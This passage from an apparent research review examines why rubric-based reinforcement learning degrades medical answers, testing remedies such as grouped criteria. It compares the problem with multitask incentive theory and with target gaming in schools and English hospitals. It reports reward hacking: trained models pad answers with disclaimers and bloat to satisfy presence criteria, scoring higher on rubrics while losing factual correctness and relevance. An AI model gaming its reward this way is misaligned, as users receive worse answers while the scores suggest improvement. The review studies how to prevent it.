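The size of the fall depends on the judge. Scores fell from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna, which is from another model family, and from 78.0 to 69.8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge. No clinicians scored these answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels on HealthBench almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where its choice was consistent, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

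### Controls

To find the cause, the researchers varied the reward and kept the questions the same. In one variant, they sorted each checklist's criteria into two to five groups without changing the wording, and a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. Their proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each one as a short description, ending with a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. For the car accident, the four groups covered recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

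| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

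Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered 32% of the lost appropriateness, and rating the checklist as a whole recovered 38%. Both methods also raised coverage, so the weighted sum was not Pareto-optimal on these two scores.

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, while the grouped criteria produced much longer answers that scored higher.

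The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have made up about 38% of the total afterward. The change did not help. Either the critical criteria were still too hard to meet, or the model was already meeting many of them but making the relevant advice hard to find. The appropriateness score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it also reflects how clearly an answer presents its advice.

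The researchers also fine-tuned the model on example answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. This supervised training raised appropriateness to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric. A model of this size can therefore do well on both measures, and learning from answers selected by rubric does not in itself cause the collapse. However, supervised training lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

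One weakness of the grouping experiment is that the judge decided whether a response met a whole group of criteria, instead of marking each criterion separately and having a program combine the results. Grouping therefore changed the judge's task as well as how the scores were combined, and a judge that reads related criteria together may be stricter or notice different things.

### What a criterion is worth inside a group

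Suppose a group of criteria has combined weight Wₖ, out of a total W for the whole checklist. If the model meets the criteria independently of one another, the group's expected contribution to the reward is

(Wₖ / W) × (the product of all the pⱼ in the group)

Differentiating with respect to pᵢ removes pᵢ from the product, so the marginal value of criterion i is

(Wₖ / W) × (the product of the other pⱼ in the group)

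Meeting a criterion adds little to the expected reward if the model will probably fail another in the group, and adds the most if that criterion is the only one missing. For example, a model might meet the three equally weighted criteria on a checklist with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows how much the expected reward rises per unit increase in each probability.

| Probability of meeting the criterion | Weighted sum | All three grouped |
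|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

The three criteria count equally under the weighted sum, but grouping them makes the hard one count nine times as much as each easy one.

The drawback is a sparser signal, because a response now earns the reward only 8.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). With eight rollouts per question, there is a 51% chance that none earns it, and the question then contributes nothing to the update. Under the weighted sum, all eight rollouts get the same total only about 10% of the time.

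Most of the lost signal concerns the easy criteria. The eight rollouts differ on the hard criterion for 57% of questions, and the grouped reward still gives a signal for 49%. But if the model meets the hard criterion only 1% of the time, 94% of questions give no signal, and the model stops learning the easy criteria too.

Long groups of criteria have the same problem even when each criterion is fairly easy. A response that meets each of 30 criteria with probability 0.9 meets all of them only 4% of the time. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of eight rollouts received identical rewards. The merged version matched ProRubric on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage. Other yes-or-no rewards can be much sparser. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026)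 reports that a hit-or-miss reward for document retrieval varied within only 6.5% of rollout groups.

### How strict should the grouping be?

Strict grouping may not be essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, compared with 36.8 for the strict version. Rating the whole checklist at once, without any groups, did equally well. The formula above describes only the strict version, so it can't fully explain why these methods helped. In all of them, no criterion earns points on its own.

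Results from other projects differ on how strict the reward should be. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), models learned to follow instructions that came with a rubric. Rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding responses in proportion to the number of criteria met. The benchmark's scoring also favors meeting every criterion, which may have given the strict reward an advantage.

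Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found the opposite. They marked which criteria depend on others, as credit for using evidence depends on getting the facts right. A strict version of their method removed credit whenever a prerequisite failed, and a softer version only reduced it. Suppose the judge gives a criterion a score of 0.9 and its strong prerequisite a score of 0.1. The softer version keeps all of the credit if the prerequisite holds and 20% if it fails, so the score becomes

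0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

On 500 HealthBench conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after training on the weighted sum, 54.6 with the strict version and 62.9 with the softer one. Each score is an average of three runs. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules discard valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. When they kept the weighted sum but wrote the prerequisites into the criteria, they got about half of the softer version's improvement across three benchmarks, so the wording of the criteria matters as well as how the scores are combined.

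*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the conditional rewards discussed earlier to questions about images, setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, but it included several other changes, so it is unclear how much this rule helped.

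### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

A rubric can also mislead because it omits important failures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three stronger models then compared it with the untrained model. In the medical run with a reliable training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them.

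The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this pattern to the criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content held only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for those requiring safety disclaimers it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. On criteria about errors and unwanted content, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in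 length.

This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Training on an ordinary RubricHub reward reduced the share of unwanted-content criteria the model met, by 3.2 points. Adding an objective for precision, which discourages unnecessary content, raised that share by 5.7 points and kept nearly all of the gains on presence criteria.

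The clinical experiment offers evidence for both explanations. Regrouping the unchanged criteria helped, which missing criteria alone can't explain. But adding one criterion to every checklist also helped. It required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and it raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The improvement is not surprising, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure and made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. It does show that a weighted sum can work better when the rubric includes the right criterion.

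Judge errors are a third cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality fell more than twice as much when the training judge was less reliable. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting a response that met only part of a compound requirement. This is a particular risk for grouped criteria, which work only if the judge enforces every part.

### A remedy that falls short of the untrained model

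ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. With the larger model, the scores were 45.8 and 62.5. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the way the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still earn points. ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

ProRubric scores 8.4 points higher than the untrained model on coverage and 17.3 points lower on appropriateness. That is an overall improvement only if a point of coverage is worth more than about two points of appropriateness. Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

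A penalty for departing from the untrained model reduced the damage. With a strong penalty, the weighted sum scored 49.3 for appropriateness, but its coverage score of 28.4 was only slightly above the untrained model's. With a quarter of that penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. Combining grouping with a moderate penalty kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage.

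### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the experiment in three other domains. They scored appropriateness on four general criteria: whether a response dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided needless or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The changes are averages over three seeds.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric |
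|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The share of the loss that came from adding up the criteria varied between domains. In the one seed for which all the comparisons are reported, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered the whole loss in dialogue, about a third in medicine and about a quarter in science. Rating the whole checklist at once was no more effective in science, where it recovered 0.5 to 3.2 points depending on the seed, compared with 7.5 points for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

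Science rubrics also had fewer criteria, averaging 7.5 per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains. They often required a derivation, so mentioning the right term wasn't enough. The domains therefore differ in both subject and rubric design, and four domains are too few to separate their effects.

It is unclear whether the science answers got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 blind comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons it decided. The trained model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. For someone surveying a research field, the added completeness could be worth the repetition. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

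Writing is the clearest exception, since appropriateness rose under the weighted sum and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The compensation argument does not predict this, because the writing rubrics also rewarded extra material. The researchers suggest that the writing model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. However, when they edited untrained answers in each way, placement made little clear difference to the reward, so the improvement in writing remains unexplained.

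## Incentives and effort in organizations: theory and experiments

An employer who pays for several kinds of work has much the same problem as a trainer who adds up points on a checklist, because a worker can earn more by doing more of one task and less of another. Economists use the term effort substitution for a worker's shift of effort between tasks when rewards change. The multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom shows when to expect it.

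### A worker with two tasks

In the model, the worker receives a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Let e₁ and e₂ be the effort on two tasks, and p₁ and p₂ the pay rates. Suppose that measured performance is effort plus luck, and that effort costs the worker

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + 0.5e₁e₂

The last term makes the tasks substitutes, because effort on one raises the cost of an extra unit of effort on the other. The worker adds effort to each task until an extra unit costs as much as it pays:

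p₁ = e₁ + 0.5e₂ and p₂ = e₂ + 0.5e₁

Solving these equations gives

e₁ = (4p₁ − 2p₂)/3 and e₂ = (4p₂ − 2p₁)/3

Effort on each task therefore rises with its own rate and falls with the other task's rate. If the last term of the cost is negative instead, the tasks are complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier. For example, a teacher might find it easier to teach reasoning after teaching basic skills well. The table shows what happens when the employer raises the rate for task 1 and keeps the rate for task 2 at 0.5.

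| Rate for task 1 | e₁, substitutes | e₂, substitutes | e₁, complements | e₂, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

With substitutes, the worker abandons task 2 even though its rate hasn't changed. Total effort rises from 0.73 to 1, so the employer may gain if the two tasks are interchangeable, but the employer loses badly if both are essential. Raising the rate for task 2 to 0.7 at the same time would have kept e₂ at 0.27 and still increased e₁ to 0.87. With complements, a higher rate for task 1 increases effort on both tasks.

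### How noise in one measure weakens incentives for the other

Workers in the model dislike risk. If pay depends partly on luck, the employer has to compensate them for the uncertainty, and this costs more when the measure is noisier. The employer should therefore pay a lower rate for a task that is hard to measure. Workers would then shift effort to the other task if its rate stayed the same, so the best rate for that task falls too.

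Suppose each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, who measures task 1 perfectly. Suppose also that the worker takes satisfaction in task 2 worth 0.5 per unit of effort, and so does some of it even without pay. Let n be the worker's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the noise in task 2's measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then gives

p₂ = 1/(1 + n) and p₁ = 1 − cn/(1 + n)

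where c is 0.5 for the substitutes above and −0.5 for the complements.

| Noise, n | Best rate, task 2 | Best rate, task 1 (substitutes) | Best rate, task 1 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| No usable measure | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the best rate for task 1 falls by half, even though task 1 is measured perfectly. The worker's effort on task 1 stays at 0.33 in every row because task 2 also pays less and so draws less attention away from task 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. When the tasks are complements, the employer should pay more for task 1 because this also encourages task 2.

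They consider a worker who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. If the employer can't measure one task, any incentive pay for the other leads the worker to put all their effort into it. They apply this to home remodeling, where a contractor's attention to detail is hard to measure but finishing on time is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result depends on their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without incentive pay and will divide it as the customer asks.

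Splitting the work between people can also help. In a two-worker version of their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do the rest.

### Unmeasured tasks and costly tasks

In the remodeling example, the contractor neglects attention to detail, which the contract does not reward. This is like a model neglecting a held-out criterion, so it is not collapse as defined here. A closer match is a worker paid for two measured tasks, one of which takes more effort.

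A worker may still put some effort into the harder of two tasks. In the worked example with substitutes, equal rates of 1 produce an effort of 0.67 on each task. If the squared term for task 2 triples, effort on task 2 falls to 0.18 and effort on task 1 rises to 0.91. Effort on task 2 stays above zero because the first few units are still easy.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, study a case where neglect is complete. Their worker's cost is

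(e₁ + λe₂)²/2

with λ above 1, so an extra unit of effort on task 2 always costs λ times as much as one on task 1. With equal pay rates, the worker does only task 1, even if the difference in cost is tiny. Task 1 also never saturates in this model, so the worker has no reason to move on to task 2 later.

An employer who knew λ could pay λ times as much for task 2, and the worker would be willing to do both. In the model, however, some workers find task 1 easier and others task 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed pay rates will then get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

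One proposed remedy is to keep workers uncertain about which task will pay. Suppose λ is 1.2. If the employer pays a rate of 1 for each task, the worker's efforts are 1 and 0. If the employer instead pays a rate of 2 for a single task, chosen by an unpredictable coin toss, a worker with a risk aversion of 1 chooses efforts of 0.46 and 0.37, doing both tasks as a form of insurance. However, total effort falls, and the employer has to compensate the worker for the added risk. Random schemes can still beat every fixed one if the employer needs both tasks enough, for example when the difference in cost between them is very small.

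This remedy would not work for a network trained with plain gradient steps. Switching at random between two rewards gives the same average update as weighting each by one half, and the training has no penalty for risk that would favor hedging between them.

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study a similar problem but find that a different scheme works best. It reserves large rewards for success on several tasks at once, so that the worker treats the tasks as complements. This is much like grouping the criteria on a checklist.

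### A quantity bonus in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested the case of one measured and one unmeasured task on 126 workers at five factories in Fujian province. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and accessories for navigation devices, and did not know they were in an experiment. The factories normally inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made them, so workers had little reason to think a defect would be traced to them. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item and record who made it.

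Each session began with a period of normal work. Half of the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next period, the groups switched. The target was about 24% above average output. In one session, the bonus added about 40% to a typical day's pay.

About half of the workers normally earned a flat hourly wage, and the rest earned a piece rate, a payment for each unit. The table shows averages from the 2013 working paper by Hong and colleagues. The defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that a worker made.

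| Usual pay | Measure | Normal work | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Units per hour | 68 | 89 | 117 |
| Flat wage | Defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Piece rate | Units per hour | 568 | 576 | 595 |
| Piece rate | Defect rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bonus raised workers' productivity, relative to their own earlier output, by about 65% for those on flat wages and 5% for those on piece rates. The paper gives the first figure as 50%, but this is a difference in logarithms. For workers on flat wages, defects also rose by a statistically significant amount. The paper puts this rise at 97%, again using logarithms, but that figure is hard to interpret because a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero. The average defect rates in the paper's table rose by about two-thirds.

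The increase in defects was not statistically significant for workers on piece rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to the most they could produce, so the bonus had little effect on how they divided their effort. This fits a version of the model in which extra effort becomes much harder as workers do more. But the estimated increase for these workers was also positive, and it was too imprecise to show that they responded differently from the others. The two groups worked in different factories on different products, and the researchers did not randomly assign their usual pay schemes.

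The experiment is good evidence of effort substitution among workers on flat wages, but it doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake. Output rose far more than defects did in absolute terms, and the researchers did not examine whether the factories profited. A manufacturer that can fix defects cheaply might accept the trade-off.

### When a piece rate improved quality

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found the opposite effect on quality. They hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters for a charity, and randomly assigned them to earn either a flat $9 an hour or $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope (about $10.60 an hour in total). They later had every envelope checked.

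| Average | Flat wage, 35 workers | Piece rate, 31 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per 100 envelopes | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Other packing errors per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Record-keeping errors per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |

The piece rate did not increase output, and the small drop in the table could be due to chance. Record-keeping errors fell significantly, even though record-keeping took time and slowed down the paid work. Critical errors, such as sending one person's letter to another, also fell, but the evidence was weaker after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

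Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that workers learned about their employer from the pay scheme. An employer who pays by the piece must be able to count each person's output, and can probably check its quality too. New temporary workers could not know how closely anyone would inspect their work, so the piece rate may have made them more careful. In the researchers' mathematical model, this inference can lead workers to increase both quantity and quality. Factory workers in Fujian, by contrast, knew from experience that inspections were rare.

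They tested the explanation in a laboratory, where students played managers and workers. On average, a quarter of the managers could detect and fine poor quality and could use piece rates for free. The others could not detect poor quality and had to pay to use piece rates. Workers did not know which kind of manager they had, and chose 1 or 2 for quantity and 1 or 2 for quality. In some sessions a computer picked the pay scheme at random, so workers could learn nothing about the manager from it. The table gives average choices in sessions where students kept the same role throughout.

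| Who chose the pay scheme | Quantity, flat | Quality, flat | Quantity, piece rate | Quality, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Manager | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A piece rate increased quantity and reduced quality when the computer chose, as the standard model predicts, but it increased both when managers chose. The experiment shows that the inference can reverse the usual effect. It does not show that this happened among the envelope packers, because the researchers did not vary the packers' beliefs about inspection.

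The packers on piece rates also earned about $1.60 more, so they might have worked more carefully out of gratitude. To test this, the researchers paid another group $18 an hour after advertising a wage between $9 and $18. This group made fewer record-keeping errors than the group paid a flat $9, but the difference was only marginally significant and weakened after adjustment. Gratitude for a much smaller raise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the extra care under piece rates.

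### Paying for accuracy as well as output

Employers can also reward quality directly. In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) hired 60 students in Shenzhen to enter survey answers into a computer, and 59 completed the internship. For seven working days, the students earned a flat 50 yuan a day. For the next ten, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work that day. A student who entered 50 questionnaires with an error rate of 4% would earn 60 yuan without a check and 56.4 yuan with one.

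Managers checked half of the morning shift each day but only a tenth of the afternoon shift, so the average fine for the same error rate was five times as high in the morning. The researchers assigned students to shifts at random and could count every error because another company had already entered the same data.

| Shift | Errors, flat pay | Errors, piece rate | Words per day, flat pay | Words per day, piece rate |
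|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked often | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |
| Checked rarely | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |

Output rose under the piece rate whether checks were rare or frequent, but errors rose with rare checks and fell slightly with frequent ones. The difference between the two changes in error rates was statistically significant, so stronger incentives for accuracy seem to have prevented the usual loss of quality. In a weighted sum of output and accuracy, frequent checks correspond to a larger weight on accuracy.

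The rise in output is harder to attribute to the piece rate, because every student switched to it on the same day and may also have become faster with practice. Under flat pay, the frequently checked shift entered about 20% fewer words and made no fewer errors. Heywood and colleagues suggest that checks without rewards discouraged the students, though working in the morning could also have made a difference.

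Heywood and colleagues also found that students who considered the job meaningful, or thought other internships would be hard to find, entered more words and made fewer errors. Those who had expected higher pay entered more words but made more errors. The researchers estimate that committed students on flat pay with few checks would perform about as well as uncommitted students on piece rates with many checks. An employer might therefore choose between careful hiring and close monitoring. But the estimate relies on attitudes that the researchers observed and did not assign, so hiring for commitment might not have the same effect.

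In other experiments where both tasks paid, people also followed the rewards. *Missing the forest for the trees* (Dadon and Zultan, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which Rubin and colleagues paid participants for every sum they submitted, plus a bonus for each correct answer. A larger bonus led to more correct answers but fewer answers overall. *Dividing attention between tasks* (Farmer, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) found that participants switching between two rewarded tasks learned within a few minutes to divide their time in a way that earned close to the maximum.

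In the economic models, a worker neglects a task because doing so maximizes pay minus the cost of effort, so the remedy is to change the pay. This explanation does not fit some of the language models discussed earlier. For example, the mathematics model trained by Yuan and colleagues neglected accuracy even though another training method scored higher on the same weighted sum.

People do not always adjust fully when incentives change. Proctor and Pick report that participants in an earlier experiment shifted effort toward better-paid tasks, but that the old payoffs still influenced them after a switch. Dadon and Zultan found a similar asymmetry when they changed what managers could see. Students acting as workers had a minute to add sets of numbers, and managers chose their bonus after seeing an unreliable score. In one condition, submitting more answers tended to raise that score even if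 the answers were wrong. Removing this advantage increased the number of correct answers, but introducing it did not reduce it. Habits from the first condition could explain both results.

Reviews that combine many studies have produced conflicting results on whether financial incentives are related to the quality of work. *Are financial incentives related to performance?* (Jenkins, Mitra and colleagues, 1998) combined 39 studies and found a correlation of 0.34 between financial incentives and the quantity of work, but no relationship with quality. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) reviewed 146 studies and found larger effects on qualitative measures (0.39 standard deviations) than on quantitative ones (0.28). Testing for effort substitution would require separating schemes that paid for quality from schemes that ignored it, which neither average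 does.

The experiments with two paid tasks also do not directly test what happens when one task takes more effort than the other. Heywood and colleagues varied the expected fine for errors, and Rubin and colleagues varied the bonus for correct answers. A closer test of collapse would keep the rewards fixed and make one task more laborious.

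## Schools, hospitals and firms with several targets

When officials judge a school by how many pupils pass an exam, every pass counts the same, but some pupils need much more teaching than others to reach the pass mark. This is close to a test in which the rewards stay fixed and one task takes more work. Targets in hospitals and firms are harder to interpret because staff may respond in several ways. They may pursue the target that takes the least work, neglect whatever nobody measures, or falsify the figures, and only the first of these resembles collapse onto the easiest objective.

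### Pupils near the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 50, an hour of extra teaching raises one pupil's score by one point, and a teacher has 60 hours to spare. The teacher can bring 30 pupils from 48 to 50, or two pupils from 20 to 50. Officials who count passes will see 30 from the first choice and two from the second, although both raise the average score by the same amount.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. The district began holding schools accountable for test results in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act added a similar system in 2002. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took an exam after each reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores but took it before. After both reforms, reading and math scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.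 The required standard also varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention accordingly.

Teachers therefore seem to have focused on the pupils they could most easily get to pass. The exam also measured the weakest pupils, so the problem was not a missing measure, and the pattern can arise without anyone falsifying scores. But the evidence that teachers shifted their attention comes from test scores, not from records of how they spent their time. A clear case of collapse also requires that extra teaching would have raised the weakest pupils' scores, and the fact that those scores stayed flat doesn't establish this.

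An earlier assessment, *Test-Based Accountability* (Loveless, 2005), was more favorable. It reported that states with accountability systems were outperforming the others, and that the harms documented so far seemed "temporary and malleable." Both this and the later finding could be right, since a state's average can rise while its weakest pupils gain nothing. If attention follows the standard, officials can redirect it by changing the standard, though another group of pupils may then lose out.

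### Family doctors paid by indicator

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which originally paid family practices for their performance on more than 150 indicators of care. These payments made up 20–25% of a practice's income. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tracked 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. Quality improved substantially on all of them between 2001 and 2007, but unrewarded care improved less than earlier trends predicted. Doran and colleagues therefore concluded that the rewards had slightly harmed unrewarded care.

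The most recent review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), covers 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data to compare indicators with their earlier trends. The table gives the median difference from those trends in percentage points.

| Type of care | Rewarded, 1 year | Rewarded, 3 years | Never rewarded, 3 years | Reward withdrawn, 3 years |
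|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checks | +5.8 | +0.6 | −4.3 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks | +24.3 | +10.1 | no data | −46.1 |
| Patient outcomes | +2.6 | −0.7 | no data | −12.7 |
| Treatments | +3.8 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −1.9 | −12.8 |

A doctor can do a simple check, such as measuring blood pressure, in any consultation. A complex one, such as screening the eyes of patients with diabetes, usually needs a separate arrangement. Complex checks improved about four times as much as simple ones in the first year, whereas simple checks should have improved most if practices had pursued the easiest targets.

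That is evidence against collapse, but it has two weaknesses. Indicators with low starting scores improved more (the correlation was −0.77 at one year), so simple checks may have had less room to improve. The scores also come from medical records, and Ho and colleagues note that better recording is hard to distinguish from better care. Outcomes such as blood pressure control barely changed, which could reflect the limits of treatment as much as doctors' priorities.

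Among the unrewarded activities, simple checks fell below their trend but treatments did not. Simple checks may compete with rewarded work for consultation time, but the comparison between checks and treatments rests on only 19 indicators from one paper.

*Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care* (Campbell and colleagues, 2009) examined care for asthma, diabetes and heart disease in 42 primary care practices, twice before a pay-for-performance scheme began and twice afterward. According to a summary by HCPLive, a medical news site, improvement sped up for two of the three conditions, but the acceleration did not last. By 2007, unrewarded aspects of care had become worse for patients with asthma or heart disease. Because the study measured care only twice before the scheme, it can't establish whether an earlier trend was already changing. Overall, the evidence suggests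 that effort went to what the scheme rewarded and that some unrewarded care became modestly worse as a result.

In at least one case, the easiest way to meet a target was to change what was recorded. *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* (Coleman, 2010) reviewed targets for advising patients to quit smoking and found strong observational evidence that doctors merely became more likely to record the advice. This need not be dishonest, since they may previously have given advice without writing it down. Doctors who prioritised the best-paid targets would not necessarily have done the most good, either. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2012) compared the size of the payments with the expected benefits in lives saved and in years of healthy life, and found no relationship.

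Two other schemes show no sign of such harm. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal's *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (2009) compared medical groups in the United States before and after a large program began, relative to a control group. It found neither a major improvement in rewarded care nor a notable disruption of other care. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (2012) linked a bonus scheme for hospitals in one region to 890 fewer deaths over 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 260 to 1,500. The death rate for pneumonia fell by 1.9 percentage points, while smaller falls for heart attacks and heart failure could be due to chance. Hospitals there received larger bonuses than those in a similar American program and invested more in improving quality, so the scheme may have increased total effort as well as redirecting it.

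### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the English health service published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each of its organizations. The rating drew on about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key targets, including several for waiting times, had priority. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements on these targets. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003 almost no one in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, 10% of those on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long.

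Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Auditors found that nine hospital organizations had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In later spot checks on 41 organizations, they found deliberate misreporting at three.

Other gains worsened care that the targets left out. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival, which kept the ambulances from other people who needed them.

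Ambulance response times provide the closest match to collapse. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, wherever they occurred. Critics alleged that some services met it by moving depots from the countryside to towns, where calls are quicker to reach. Rural calls still counted toward the target, but reaching each one in time took more resources. Bevan and Hood report these as strong allegations and give no figures on how many services did this.

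Patient surveys suggest that waits in emergency departments really got shorter. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so the records overstated performance, unless patients misremembered. Bevan and Hood conclude that no one knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the data systematically.

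### Easier patients first

A heavy workload can also push people toward easier work, even when they have no target to meet. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) analyzed more than 90,000 visits over two years to one hospital's emergency department and reconstructed which patients were waiting each time a doctor chose the next one. Doctors were more likely to choose easier patients when the department was busier.

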